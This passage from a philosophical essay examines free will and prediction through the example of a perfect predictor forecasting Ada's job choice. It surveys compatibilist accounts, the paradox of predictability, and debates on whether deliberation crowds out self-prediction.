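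So Lewis's distinction shows that the consequence argument does not refute compatibilism, because a compatibilist can consistently deny its conclusion. It does not show that Ada has the ability in dispute. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends her alternatives in another way. He thinks free will requires more than one possible course of action, but not unpredictability. On the theory he developed in earlier work, what is possible for an agent depends on a description of her as an agent, in terms of her beliefs, desires and options. Many different brain states fit that description of Ada at noon. Some may lead to A and some to B, even if each leads to only one of them. The reader knows exactly which brain state she is in. List would say that this doesn't close her options, because they exist at a level of description that leaves out such details. A critic will answer that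 she is in only one of these brain states, and that it leads to B.

### What control might consist in

Other compatibilists try to say what control is without settling whether Ada could have taken A. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Someone addicted to a drug may want it and also want not to want it. If he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire he did not want to act on, and he does not take the drug of his own free will. Frankfurt contrasted this man with a "wanton", who has cravings but does not care which of them he acts on. On this view, a person's will is free when she can have the will she wants.

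Ada wants harder work, and she also wants more money. Suppose she wants the desire for harder work to decide her choice. If it does, she has what Frankfurt says matters, and it makes no difference that the reader knew which desire would win. But suppose the way B presented its salary moved her more than the work did, without her noticing. Then she was influenced by something she would not have wanted to influence her, and she has less control than she thinks. The reader could see this at noon, before she could have found out, but did not cause it.

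The usual objection is that higher-order desires are still only desires. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why they should represent the person any more than her other desires do. If Ada's schooling had given her both a wish to enter B's profession and a wish to be moved by that wish, she would pass Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt accepted such results and held that it does not matter how a person came to be as she is. Many people find that hard to believe when they imagine someone else designing her desires.

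John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), looked instead at the process that leads to the act. They argued that responsibility requires "guidance control", which they distinguished from the power to choose between open alternatives. A person has guidance control if the process is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. To be moderately responsive, the process must lead her to recognise reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and in at least one possible situation it must lead her to act differently because she has sufficient reason to. The process becomes her own partly through her history, as she comes to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame.

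We can apply this to Ada by keeping her way of deciding the same and changing the reasons. Would she have taken A if she had learned at two o'clock that B was a front for fraud? If A had offered equally hard work closer to home, would she have noticed that this counted in its favour? Both answers can be yes even if determinism is true, because the earlier facts are different in these cases. A perfect reader could work out the answers better than Ada could. If she does respond to reasons, the reader's forecast has to depend on them too, so the forecast on the card would have been "A" if news of the fraud had been on its way to her.

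Requiring only one possible response to a reason is a weak condition. Alfred Mele described a man whose agoraphobia keeps him at home even on the day of his daughter's wedding, but who would leave if the house caught fire. He seems to meet the condition, although few people would blame him for missing the wedding. A stricter condition would exclude him, but its defenders would have to say how many reasons a person may ignore and still be responsible, which is no harder to answer if determinism is true.

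### Taking the reader out of the story

Suppose there was never a reader or an envelope. Ada spends her afternoon as before and accepts B at five, and her choice has all the same causes. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) points out that the planets followed the laws of gravitation long before anyone knew them. Likewise, if determinism is true, Ada's choice was determined whether or not anyone calculated it. Neither the consequence argument nor Robert Sapolsky's recent case against free will, which traces each act to earlier causes "all the way down", involves a reader. So if foresight by calculation seems to take away Ada's freedom, the threat must come from the determinism that makes the calculation possible.

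This argument works for a reader that calculates and stays silent, but not for one that opens the envelope or plants a doubt. It also leaves open whether Ada has lost something else. If someone secretly films her through a window, her afternoon goes exactly as it would have otherwise, but she may still have reason to complain.

Klein, in *Be Careful What You Wish for* (2023), thinks determinism would take away much more than free will. Under what he calls Laplacean determinism, every event is physical and fully caused by earlier physical events. Intention and other forms of mental agency would then be "tricks of the mind", he writes, which mislead us into believing that what we want makes a difference. If he is right, removing the reader is little comfort to Ada, since she never controlled anything.

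Klein argues that people who accept Laplacean determinism must also accept the absurd consequence that human beings can foresee the future. Suppose you intend to be at your office at noon tomorrow, and at noon you are there. If your intention had no effect on your movements, then you somehow knew in advance where your body would be, although only the demon could have calculated it.

But determinism alone does not imply that intentions do nothing. Klein gets that result by adding that mental events are either inert by-products of the brain or illusions. If Ada's intention is a state of her brain, as he says the most popular physicalist theory holds, then it has whatever effects that state has, including her telephone call. He objects that a physical intention could at most contain information about the present. But she doesn't need to calculate the future to know that she will ring B. She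 knows because she has decided to, and the decision will help to cause the call. Klein's office example is a good argument against inert intentions, and he grants that it poses a problem for them, but it gives a determinist no reason to think that Ada's deliberation was a trick.

### People and things to be managed

P. F. Strawson thought philosophers on both sides were looking for the basis of responsibility in the wrong place. In his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he began from the feelings people have when they deal with each other as persons, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. These feelings respond to the good or ill will others show us. He contrasted them with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a case to treat, train, handle or avoid. We may still pity or fear him, but we do not resent him or really argue with him.

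Suppose Ada had promised A that she would accept, and A's manager resents her for breaking her word. He might stop if he learned that B had lied to her about A. That would excuse what she did, but he would still regard her as someone who can be held to a promise. His attitude to her would change more deeply if he learned that she was severely deluded. Strawson argued that determinism gives us neither kind of reason to stop resenting people, because it does not show that nobody ever acts from ill will or that everybody is deluded. He also doubted that human beings could give up resentment and gratitude altogether, because they are part of ordinary relationships.

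A perfect reader would know Ada's will exactly. It might find that she had agonised over the promise and misunderstood its terms, which would be a reason to forgive her, or that she had never meant to keep it, which would be a reason to resent her more. Neither discovery requires the reader to see her as a thing. It would have to do so only if seeing every cause of her decision meant no longer seeing it as a decision. Daniel Dennett raised the question of whether it does with a story about Martians.

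Still, Strawson's reply is less reassuring about the reader than about the manager. He noted that we can take the objective attitude even towards normal adults, out of policy or curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. We usually cannot sustain it for long, partly because we need other people and partly because we manage them badly. A perfect reader might have neither limitation. If it wanted Ada to change her mind, it could give her a good reason or play on her guilt, and it would know in advance which would work. That knowledge would not force it to play on her guilt. But its respect for her would have to come from something other than the needs and failures that bring humans back to treating one another as persons.

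## Whether a predictor inside the world can be perfect, from 1950

Unlike Laplace's intelligence, a scientist or machine that predicted Ada's choice would be part of the same world as Ada. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that such a predictor faces limits even if classical physics is true. If the system it is predicting receives the forecast, that system's behaviour will depend partly on what the predictor does, so the predictor must forecast its own behaviour too. Popper thought no physical predictor could fully do this. Part of his argument relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided.

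Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper took these limits to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. That does not follow, since a determined event can be unpredictable.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, asked in 1960 what a forecast would mean to the person it was about. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock. At three o'clock, the reader could then have a complete description of the states that Ada's brain will go through until she accepts B. But if the reader shows it to her, it stays accurate only if she doesn't believe it, because on this assumption any new belief changes her brain. The reader could prepare another description that allows for the effect of her believing it. That one is accurate only if she does believe it, so she would make no mistake by rejecting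 it. MacKay concluded that no such description is binding on her, meaning that she would be right to believe it and wrong to reject it. He thought her choice is logically indeterminate until she makes it, although an onlooker who says nothing may know what it will be.

The argument is much stronger for a complete description of Ada's brain than for the forecast that she will take B. A complete description has to include whether she believes that description. The forecast does not have to include whether she believes it. If her preference for B is firm enough, the forecast is true whether or not she believes it, so she would be wrong to reject it.

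Takács revived MacKay's argument in 2025 with the example of Peter, who watches a prediction of his own decision on a monitor. The laws of nature and his brain state imply a prediction P. Reading P changes his brain state, which may then imply a different prediction P′, and reading P′ changes it again. Takács infers that Peter can never be certain beforehand what he will do. But P′ can be the same as P. If it is pouring outside and the prediction is that Peter will take an umbrella, he will probably still take it after reading that. The corrections end once a prediction remains true after he reads it. Whether such a prediction exists depends on how he reacts.

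### Someone who wants to be unpredictable

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven imagined a person who wants to do whatever the predictor does not expect. Nobody shows her the forecast, but she has the same data, laws and skill in calculation as the predictor, so she works out the forecast for herself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict her even in principle, however much they knew and even if physics contained no chance. Patrick Suppes read his comments on the paper at a conference in 1963 and published them as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* in 1964, a year before Scriven's paper appeared.

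In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a gap in this argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both do enough calculation. But the predictor has to follow the avoider's calculation to the end, so the amount it needs depends on how much she does, and the amount she needs depends in the same way on how much it does. Suppose that working out the result of someone's calculation always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the avoider takes a steps and the predictor takes p, the predictor can finish only if p ≥ a + 1 and the avoider can finish only if a ≥ p + 1, so they cannot both finish.

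So for every predictor there might be an avoider it fails to predict, but it does not follow that any single avoider could evade every predictor. Ada cannot work out the reader's forecast in order to defy it, because the reader is by assumption more capable than she is. She could know the forecast only if the reader told her, and then she would not need to calculate anything.

Someone who reads a forecast of their own actions may still be unable to prove it wrong. In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), Alvin Goldman imagined finding a library book that described his whole life, including his reading of the book. A writer who allowed for each sentence's effect on him could choose sentences that would still be true after he read them. Goldman argued that a deterministic world could contain such a book. Ada's book might say that she reads page 900 at half past four, feels relieved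 to see that she will take B, and takes it. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers later objected that such a book could exist only by a run of coincidences, since every entry she reads would have to remain true after she read it. This makes the book unlikely, but Goldman's argument requires only that one such book be possible.

### The missing fixed point

In a one-page note, Josef Rukavicka argued that Laplace's demon cannot exist, because whatever it says you will do this evening, you are free to do something else. A 2014 post, *Laplace's Demon*, objects that this argument assumes the freedom in dispute. A simple machine avoids the objection. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light if someone enters the forecast "green", and a green light if someone enters "red". Such a counterpredictive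 device could work in a deterministic world. Suppose a predictor inside that world knows all the laws and the complete state of the world at some earlier time, and must enter its forecast into the box. It should be able to calculate which light will flash, but whatever it enters will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

Let p be the forecast that the reader announces to Ada, and f(p) what she does after hearing it. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point of f. If f has no fixed point, any forecast the reader announces must fail. If the forecast must be either "A" or "B", Ada's choice can depend on it in only four ways.

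| Ada's reaction | Told "A", she takes | Told "B", she takes | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A regardless | A | A | "A" |
| Takes B regardless | B | B | "B" |
| Complies | A | B | Both |
| Defies | B | A | None |

An accurate forecast is impossible only if Ada defies whatever forecast she sees. If we write 1 for A and 0 for B, defiance means that f(p) = 1 − p. An accurate forecast would then need p = 1 − p, so p = ½, which is neither A nor B. If Ada complies, either forecast would be accurate. Ismael points out that when a forecast brings about its own truth, the forecaster can choose what to say without regard to the evidence. A reader that opened the envelope in front of a compliant Ada would in effect be choosing her job.

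Forecasts that give probabilities leave more room. Suppose that Ada is only mildly contrary, and that when the reader tells her that the probability of her taking A is p, her chance of taking A becomes

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If she hears that she will certainly not take A, her chance of taking it is 0.9. If she hears that she certainly will, it falls to 0.3. A forecast of p makes her chance 0.9 − 0.6p, so the forecast is accurate when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. The reader can tell her that she has a 56.25 per cent chance of taking A, and this will still be true after she has heard it. It can also find the number by trial and error in its own calculations. A forecast of 0.9 would lower her chance to 0.36, a forecast of 0.36 would raise it to 0.684, and a forecast of 0.684 would lower it to about 0.49. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts approach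 0.5625.

Any reaction that changes gradually has such a point. At p = 0, f(p) cannot be less than p, and at p = 1 it cannot be more, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1. But an accurate probability is not perfect observation, because a reader that announces 56.25 per cent does not know which job Ada will take. If her choice is determined and the reader knows everything relevant, then each possible announcement leads with certainty to either A or B. Only forecasts of 0 and 1 could then be accurate, which leaves the four reactions in the table.

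Amanda Askell's 2019 post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes someone for whom no probability forecast is accurate once he hears it. A machine predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what people will do next, as long as they do not see its prediction. Bob, a rebel, does not do something if he hears that he will do it with a probability of 50 per cent or more, and does it if he hears a lower figure. So f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, and it never equals p because Bob's reaction jumps at exactly 0.5. If he tossed a fair coin on hearing "50 per cent", that forecast would be accurate. Some figure would also be accurate if his reaction changed very steeply but without a jump, so defeating every forecast requires a perfectly sharp threshold as well as a rebellious temperament.

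Askell finds three assumptions in the story that cannot all be true: some process always predicts accurately, some process always defies the prediction it receives, and the second process can use the first. Askell is willing to give up the first assumption and suspects this shouldn't worry us much. The machine fails only where its prediction affects what it is predicting, and we shouldn't be surprised if accurate prediction is often impossible there.

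### Why the forecast fails

Philosophers agree that no one can enter a correct forecast into a working box, but they disagree about why, and about whether this needs an explanation.

Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that whether perfect prediction is possible depends on where the predictor is. A predictor outside the universe could calculate that the one inside will enter "green" and that the box will then flash red. The box cannot react to the outside predictor's forecast, "red", because that forecast is not an event in the universe. For the predictor inside, the past and the laws already fix both what it enters and which light flashes. For its prediction to be correct, the two must also match, and nothing guarantees that they do. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts the distinction but thinks it leaves the main question open. If a predictor inside the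 world could have all the relevant information, it is still puzzling that it never can when there is a working box in its future.

Ismael argues that no predictor inside the world could have all the information. Suppose Newton's physics is true and the reader has a list of everything in the galaxy. The list does not determine what Ada will do, because something not on it could still affect her. The reader also needs to know that the list is complete, and no number of local observations can establish that.

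Relativity makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so at noon the reader can have observed only events whose light has had time to reach it. It cannot have observed an event near Neptune at noon, but light from that event will reach Ada before five and could in principle affect her choice. Looking further back does not help, because at any earlier date there were events that could affect Ada by five but not the reader by noon.

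This argument applies whether or not the reader announces its forecast, but it shows only that the reader cannot be certain. Events near Neptune seldom affect people's careers, so a reader that ignored them would almost always be right about Ada. Ismael needs a further point to explain why a predictor facing the box is always wrong. In that case, every causal path from the past to the flash passes through the forecast, so the predictor would have to know its forecast before it could work it out.

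Dorst objected in 2022 that a predictor could guess what it cannot know. If it happened to guess the complete state of the world at some past moment correctly, and calculated correctly from the true laws, its forecast should be correct, but the box would make it false. So if there is a working box in its future, the predictor must guess wrong, and limits on what it can know do not explain why.

Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael herself had given in 2016, which relies on a theory of laws like Lewis's. If laws only summarise what happens, they also summarise the predictor's forecast and the flash that falsifies it. A predictor that reasons correctly from a true starting point and a true deterministic summary cannot make a false forecast, so this one must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst compares it to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing and answer by playing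 a note on the same piano. If the notes are matched to the guesses in the wrong way, every answer changes the melody so that the guess is wrong.

Dorst admits that this explanation works only if the future does not exist yet, since otherwise the full summary is already there to guess. That view of time seems to conflict with relativity. There may be an explanation that does not need it. The past that the predictor is trying to guess contains the causes of both its guess and the box. The predictor does not guess right in any deterministic past that leads to its entering the calculated forecast in a working box. So the box does not have to affect the past to make the guess wrong, because considering only the pasts that lead to the completed experiment already excludes every past in which the guess is correct.

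Victor Gijsbers traces the failure to logic instead. In his view, the paradox has the same structure as Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. As Takács recounts, Gijsbers infers that neither the predictor's place in the universe nor whether it announces its forecast matters. A person who could run the predictor's method could work out its forecast and then defy it.

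Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, replies that the halting problem concerns what a program will do over unlimited time. We can find out what it will have done after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. Likewise, the reader only wants to know what Ada will have done by five. Takács also claims too much when she concludes from Gijsbers's argument that no deterministic system can be predicted. A proof of this kind shows that each predictor fails for some system. Ada would be such a system only if she could run the method of a mind more capable than hers.

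Syrakos thinks people in this debate have mistaken a rigged game for a discovery about determinism. He imagines a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot, the block props up the last domino so it cannot fall. Anyone who knows where the block is can predict whether the last domino will fall. But suppose the rules require a forecaster to say "it will fall" by putting the block in the nearer slot, and "it will stand" by putting it in the other. No forecast can be right, because a correct one would require the domino to fall while the block props it up, or to stand with nothing propping it up. This is not puzzling if we describe it without the word "forecast". The rules could be rigged against the forecaster because the dominoes were predictable.

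Syrakos would like people to have a free will that no physical system could have, so he has no motive to play down an argument against determinism. He is right that a box of lights can defy forecasts without being free. Still, the paradox shows that if Ada would defy any forecast she heard, nobody could correctly tell her what she will choose, even if her choice is determined. People easily make the mistake of assuming that someone with enough knowledge could always tell her.

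### Predictors and their own answers

David Wolpert proved in 2008 that some limits on prediction do not depend on speed or computing power. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) states them in terms of inference devices. An inference device is, roughly, anything that can be set up to answer a yes-or-no question. It can infer a quantity if, for each yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees the right answer. No device can infer everything, because if someone asks it "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer would be wrong.

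A second device might answer that question about the first. But if people can set up the two devices independently, the devices cannot both infer each other. Suppose we ask the first whether the second will say yes, and ask the second whether the first will say no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if their answers differ, so they cannot both be right. Ada and the reader therefore could not both read each other perfectly, but the theorem does not rule out the reader perfectly reading Ada.

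The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a limit on self-prediction from the time calculations take. Suppose a program could forecast the result of any decision procedure in fewer steps than the procedure takes. Someone could then write a procedure that runs the program to forecast its own result and returns the opposite. The forecast would be wrong, so no such program can exist. Lloyd argued in 2012 that people who decide by reasoning therefore cannot, in general, find out what they will decide faster than by deciding, and that this helps explain why their decisions feel free. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly concludes that every universal predictor is too slow for certain tasks, particularly predicting its own actions.

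This limit on predicting oneself holds only in general. Ada can know at noon that she will not work for half her present pay, without spending an afternoon on the question. The limit also does not stop other people from predicting her. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson points out that Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob to predict him. For example, one program can simulate every program that takes n² steps, using only about n^2.0001 steps itself.

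Someone can also build a device to defeat a particular predictor, even a fast one. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives a recipe for doing this to any deterministic predictor with a known time limit. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself, then makes its first output the opposite of the forecast. It can use its own description because of Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, by which, roughly, one can always write a program that has access to its own text. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) uses the same theorem to reach another impossibility result. But the experiment must run the entire predictor, and Ada's brain could not run a more capable mind.

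### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Since neither logic nor computing time prevents Alice from predicting Bob, Aaronson looked for an obstacle in physics. In quantum mechanics, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state usually changes it. If Ada's choice depended on the exact quantum states of some particles in her brain, the reader could not copy those states and run the copy ahead of her, or measure them fully without changing her. Aaronson speculated that some of these states might have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, in which case physics might not even give probabilities for how they would behave. A scan could then record everything about Ada that can be copied and still not be enough to predict which job she would take.

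*Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) connects copying and prediction more formally. It defines a measurement as unpredictable for a set of states if no machine can predict its result for every state in the set. It then argues that no such machine is possible for certain sets of states, for the same reason that no machine can copy every state in them.

Aaronson's proposal would also limit a silent reader, as long as that reader had to learn about Ada by physical means. But he offered it as a possibility for scientists to investigate, and nobody has shown that uncopyable quantum states change what a person decides. A machine that reliably predicted people's choices would be strong evidence against it. If he is right, Ada is harder to read, but she does not obviously have more control.

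In *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, Neven, Read and Rees (2021) claim that no technology could perfectly predict a human being. They argue that a system of about 100 quantum bits is already too complicated for anyone to predict even the probabilities of its outcomes, and that 100 are barely enough to describe the electrons in one protein molecule. But they allow that a quantum computer could estimate the probabilities if there were only a few possible outcomes. Ada's choice has two, and the reader has to predict only which one she picks, not where every molecule in her brain will be at five o'clock.

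### If the envelope stays sealed

Suppose Ada would defy any forecast she heard, but the reader doesn't show her its card. The paradox gives no reason to think the card is wrong. The reader can take her contrariness into account like any other fact about her, and today it makes no difference because she hears no forecast. But if the reader opened the envelope at three, Ada would learn the forecast and defy it, so the forecast would be wrong.

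So the paradox protects Ada only from a reader that tells her what she will do. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that being able to accept or reject such a forecast is a kind of control, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". A person might accept one forecast and reject another for a reason, perhaps because she finds out that the reader means to manipulate her. She could do this in a deterministic world, and it resembles the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza thought responsibility requires. But a reader that knows her reasons also knows which forecasts she would go along with, and it can choose among those.

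Takács also uses the paradox to defend free will. She assumes that free will requires acts that no predictor could calculate, and says that refuting perfect prediction removes the greatest obstacle to it. On that assumption, a reader that could calculate Ada's choice and kept quiet about it would still threaten her free will. But the assumption is doubtful. The box of lights falsifies every forecast it receives, yet it has no free will. Ada's friends can predict that she will refuse a third offer at half her pay, and this doesn't make her refusal any less free.

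Ismael's and Aaronson's arguments may prevent a silent reader inside the world from being certain about Ada, although it could still be right nearly every time. If the world is deterministic, these limits do not apply to a silent reader outside it, which knows the whole state of the world without measuring anything. That reader does not have to wait for light from Neptune or disturb a particle in Ada's brain, and she cannot find out what it has written.

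## Deliberating about a choice already predicted, from 1958

Suppose Ada does find out that the forecast on the card is "B", and she has no wish to defy it. The forecast can stay true after she believes it, but it is not obvious what is left for her to do until five. In 1958 Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart distinguished being certain what you will do because you have evidence about yourself, of the kind you might have about anyone, from being certain because you have decided. On their view, if Ada is certain on the evidence alone, she is not treating the choice as hers to make.

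Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it. Deciding means settling what to do, and someone who already knows what she will do has nothing left to settle. Ginet inferred that decisions cannot have causes, since a person could otherwise work out her own decision from its causes in advance. That inference is doubtful, because a person's decision might have causes that only someone else can trace.

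Philosophers later summed up this line of thought in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The slogan can mean several things:

- While Ada is deliberating, she cannot know which job she will take.
- While she is deliberating, she cannot have any credence about which job she will take, not even a vague one.
- She can have such a credence, but she cannot use it as a reason for taking that job.

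"Cannot" here usually means "cannot rationally". The claim about credences is the boldest, and philosophers have argued about it most.

### A ticket on one's own choice

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's control. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, quotes the remark and answers, "I don't." One of Spohn's arguments was about betting. Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, philosophers have often measured credences by the bets a person would accept. If Ada would pay up to 70 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is 70 per cent.

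Now we offer her a ticket that pays 100 if she takes A. She values B at 30 more than A, so we can count A as worth 0 and B as worth 30. If the ticket costs p, she has four options.

| | Without the ticket | With the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 0 | 100 − p |
| Takes B | 30 | 30 − p |

It makes no sense to buy the ticket and then take B. So she compares 100 − p with 30, and if the price p is below 70, she buys the ticket and takes A. By the usual measure, she has a 70 per cent credence that she will take A. But the 70 is just the prize minus the strength of her preference for B. She might have been almost sure that she would take B until someone offered her the ticket.

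The measured credence also changes with the prize. If the ticket paid 300, she would pay up to 270, which would make her credence 90 per cent. If it paid 20, she would not buy it at any price, and her credence would be zero. She would pay up to 100 for a ticket that pays 100 if she takes B, since she wants B anyway. Her credences in A and B would then be 70 and 100 per cent, although she can take only one of the jobs.

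Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses the ticket on the preferred option in another argument. If Ada would pay the full value of the prize for a ticket on B, and the price she would pay measures her credence, she must be certain that she will take B. Levi also holds that an option is available to her only if it is a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. A would then be unavailable, leaving her with only one option. The same would be true of every choice between a better and a worse option, so there would never be an option left for the principles of rational choice to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi says that she should not have credences about the options she is choosing between. He thinks these credences would be useless, though not incoherent, because she could not use them to work out what her options are worth.

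Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that being willing to buy the ticket and take A does not show that Ada is willing to buy the ticket on its own. If she had any doubt that she would go through with A, she might not want to risk the money. Levi replied that this doubt does not belong in the example, because buying the ticket and taking A is a single option she can carry out. She could consider the ticket on its own only if she did not control the choice of job, and then she would not be deliberating about which job to take.

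He seems right about the example, but his reply makes it harder to draw any conclusion about credences. If the price depends on Ada's control over the outcome, it reflects what she wants and what she can do, not what she expects. Rabinowicz himself concluded that when the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the price no longer measures the credence, though there may still be one. James Joyce similarly wrote that such credences are difficult to measure, not incoherent. Hájek has an example that does not involve a choice. Every evening he is highly confident that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying about the money.

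Hájek also finds a gap in the argument about available options. Ada may be sure she will choose the better job without knowing which one it is. She deliberates to find out, and both jobs are serious possibilities for her until she finishes. An ideally rational person might see the answer immediately, but would then not need to deliberate. And even if Ada becomes certain she will not take A, she can still call A and accept.

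If people had no credences about their present choices, the consequences would be odd. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities. When one dean adds $10,000 to the salary, she naturally thinks herself more likely to take that job, although she is still deliberating. People would also lack credences about some things other than their choices. Suppose Ada will have to move house if and only if she takes B. She could have no credence that she will move, because it would have to equal her credence that she will take B. Her friends could have credences about both, even though she has all their evidence and also knows which way she is leaning.

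So the betting argument shows that a standard way of measuring credences does not work for a choice one is now making. It does not show that one has no credence about that choice, unless credences are by definition whatever such bets reveal.

### What might be left of the slogan

Spohn also argued that credences about one's own choice are not needed for making it. To choose well, Ada needs to know what each job would lead to and how much she would like it, but not how likely she is to choose that job.

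Some versions of both evidential and causal decision theory do use these credences, as does a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. In that model, Ada might begin with a credence of one half that she will take each job. She works out how good each option looks, raises her credence in the more attractive one, and repeats this until one credence is nearly 1. But it is debatable whether these numbers are predictions. If the number for job B rises because B looks better, and not because Ada has evidence that she will take it, "half-formed intention" might be a more accurate name for it.

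Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts intentions as a special kind of belief, so he holds that a deliberating person must have beliefs about what she will do. Ramsey kept intentions and beliefs separate, so on his view she has no such belief until she has decided. Yet Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and that a free agent may set aside evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates.

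In the companion paper *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) try to identify what is right in the slogan. They first argue that gaps in a person's credences are harmless. They imagine a detective who was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now walking round the garden thinking about it. It would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent sure, and no other figure would be right either. Ada might be between credences in the same way until she decides.

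This would happen to anyone who takes time to think. Liu and Price find a deeper reason in Richard Moran's work on how people know their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Moran thinks decisions work in a similar way, so if someone asks Ada which job she is going to take, she thinks about the jobs. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. If the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, she is asking two different questions. If her second question is instead whether he expects to order toast today, he just goes back to the first question to answer it.

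On this view, Ada can come to know what she will do by deciding. While she is deciding, she cannot also predict her choice from evidence about herself, as an observer would. But suppose her phone predicts her choices from her past behaviour and shows "B: 70 per cent" while she is still deciding. Liu and Price answer that the phone is not part of the agent, because it shares no responsibility for what she decides.

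That is true, but Ada can read the figure and believe it. She might use it to warn her landlord that she will probably be moving out, and then go back to comparing the jobs. The only thing she cannot do is use it as a substitute for deciding. So the defensible view seems closer to Joyce's point about reasons than to the claim that she has no credence.

### When the choice is hard to carry out

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova complains that Hájek considers choices that are too easy, such as whether to drink red or white wine. She takes a harder case from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which means months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. Another woman always keeps such resolutions but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30 per cent. A bookmaker should offer the same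 odds on both. But the first woman would be mistaken to think of her training as the second thinks of the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. The mistake might also make her give up, and so make the bad forecast come true.

The runner would also be wrong to ignore her record. A smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try it alone, in a stressful month, and fail too. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The runner can use the evidence to judge how hard the training will be and how much help she will need.

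Vavova also suggests, more tentatively, that because the training is up to her, the runner might be more confident of success than her record supports. This is hard to accept, because her past resolutions were up to her too, and she broke 70 per cent of them. If she had raised her confidence each time for this reason, she would have been overconfident each time. Whether the outcome is up to her affects what she should do about a 30 per cent chance, but it need not change the chance itself.

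### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman agrees that people feel free when they deliberate, but he does not think the feeling depends on ignorance. In his view, an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Ada's intention to take B is her belief that she will take B because she has that belief. According to Fernandes (2016) in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Velleman thinks people have a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what they are doing, which gives them a reason to do what they expect to do. If Ada is drawn to both jobs, expecting to take either one may be enough to make her take it.

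If an agent's belief about what she will do leads her to do it, she would be right whichever action she believed she would take. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. The evidence does not dictate what she must believe about her choice, even if it conclusively shows what she will do. He compares her to a doctor who says where a nurse is about to take a patient while the nurse is listening. The nurse will go wherever he says. Someone might be able to prove that the doctor will say "the operating theatre", but if he had said "the ward", that would have been correct too. Velleman thinks we mistake this freedom to say any of several things for an open future.

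If Ada concluded "I'll take A", she would take it, and her conclusion would be correct. This would be an important difference between her and a silent reader, which would be mistaken if it wrote "A" at noon, because nothing it writes affects her.

But you may have no grounds to form a belief even if it would be true once you formed it. H. P. Grice and Rae Langton raised this objection earlier, and Fernandes develops it with the example of Carlo, a boy wondering what he will get for Christmas. His mother buys whatever he expects, so if he expects a toy bear, he will get one. Before he expects anything, though, he has no better grounds for expecting a bear than for expecting any other present. If he chooses to believe he will get a bear because he would like one, that is wishful thinking, even though the belief will come true.

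Fernandes adds that self-fulfilling beliefs can also come from ordinary evidence. If a friend tells Ada that she will take B, and Ada believes it, her belief may lead her to take B just as an intention would, though she has only taken her friend's word for it. So Velleman has not explained why people feel free about their decisions in particular. To explain that, he seems to need to assume that Ada can believe whichever option she likes is the one she will take, and that ability is at least as puzzling as the freedom he set out to explain.

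### Open as far as she can tell

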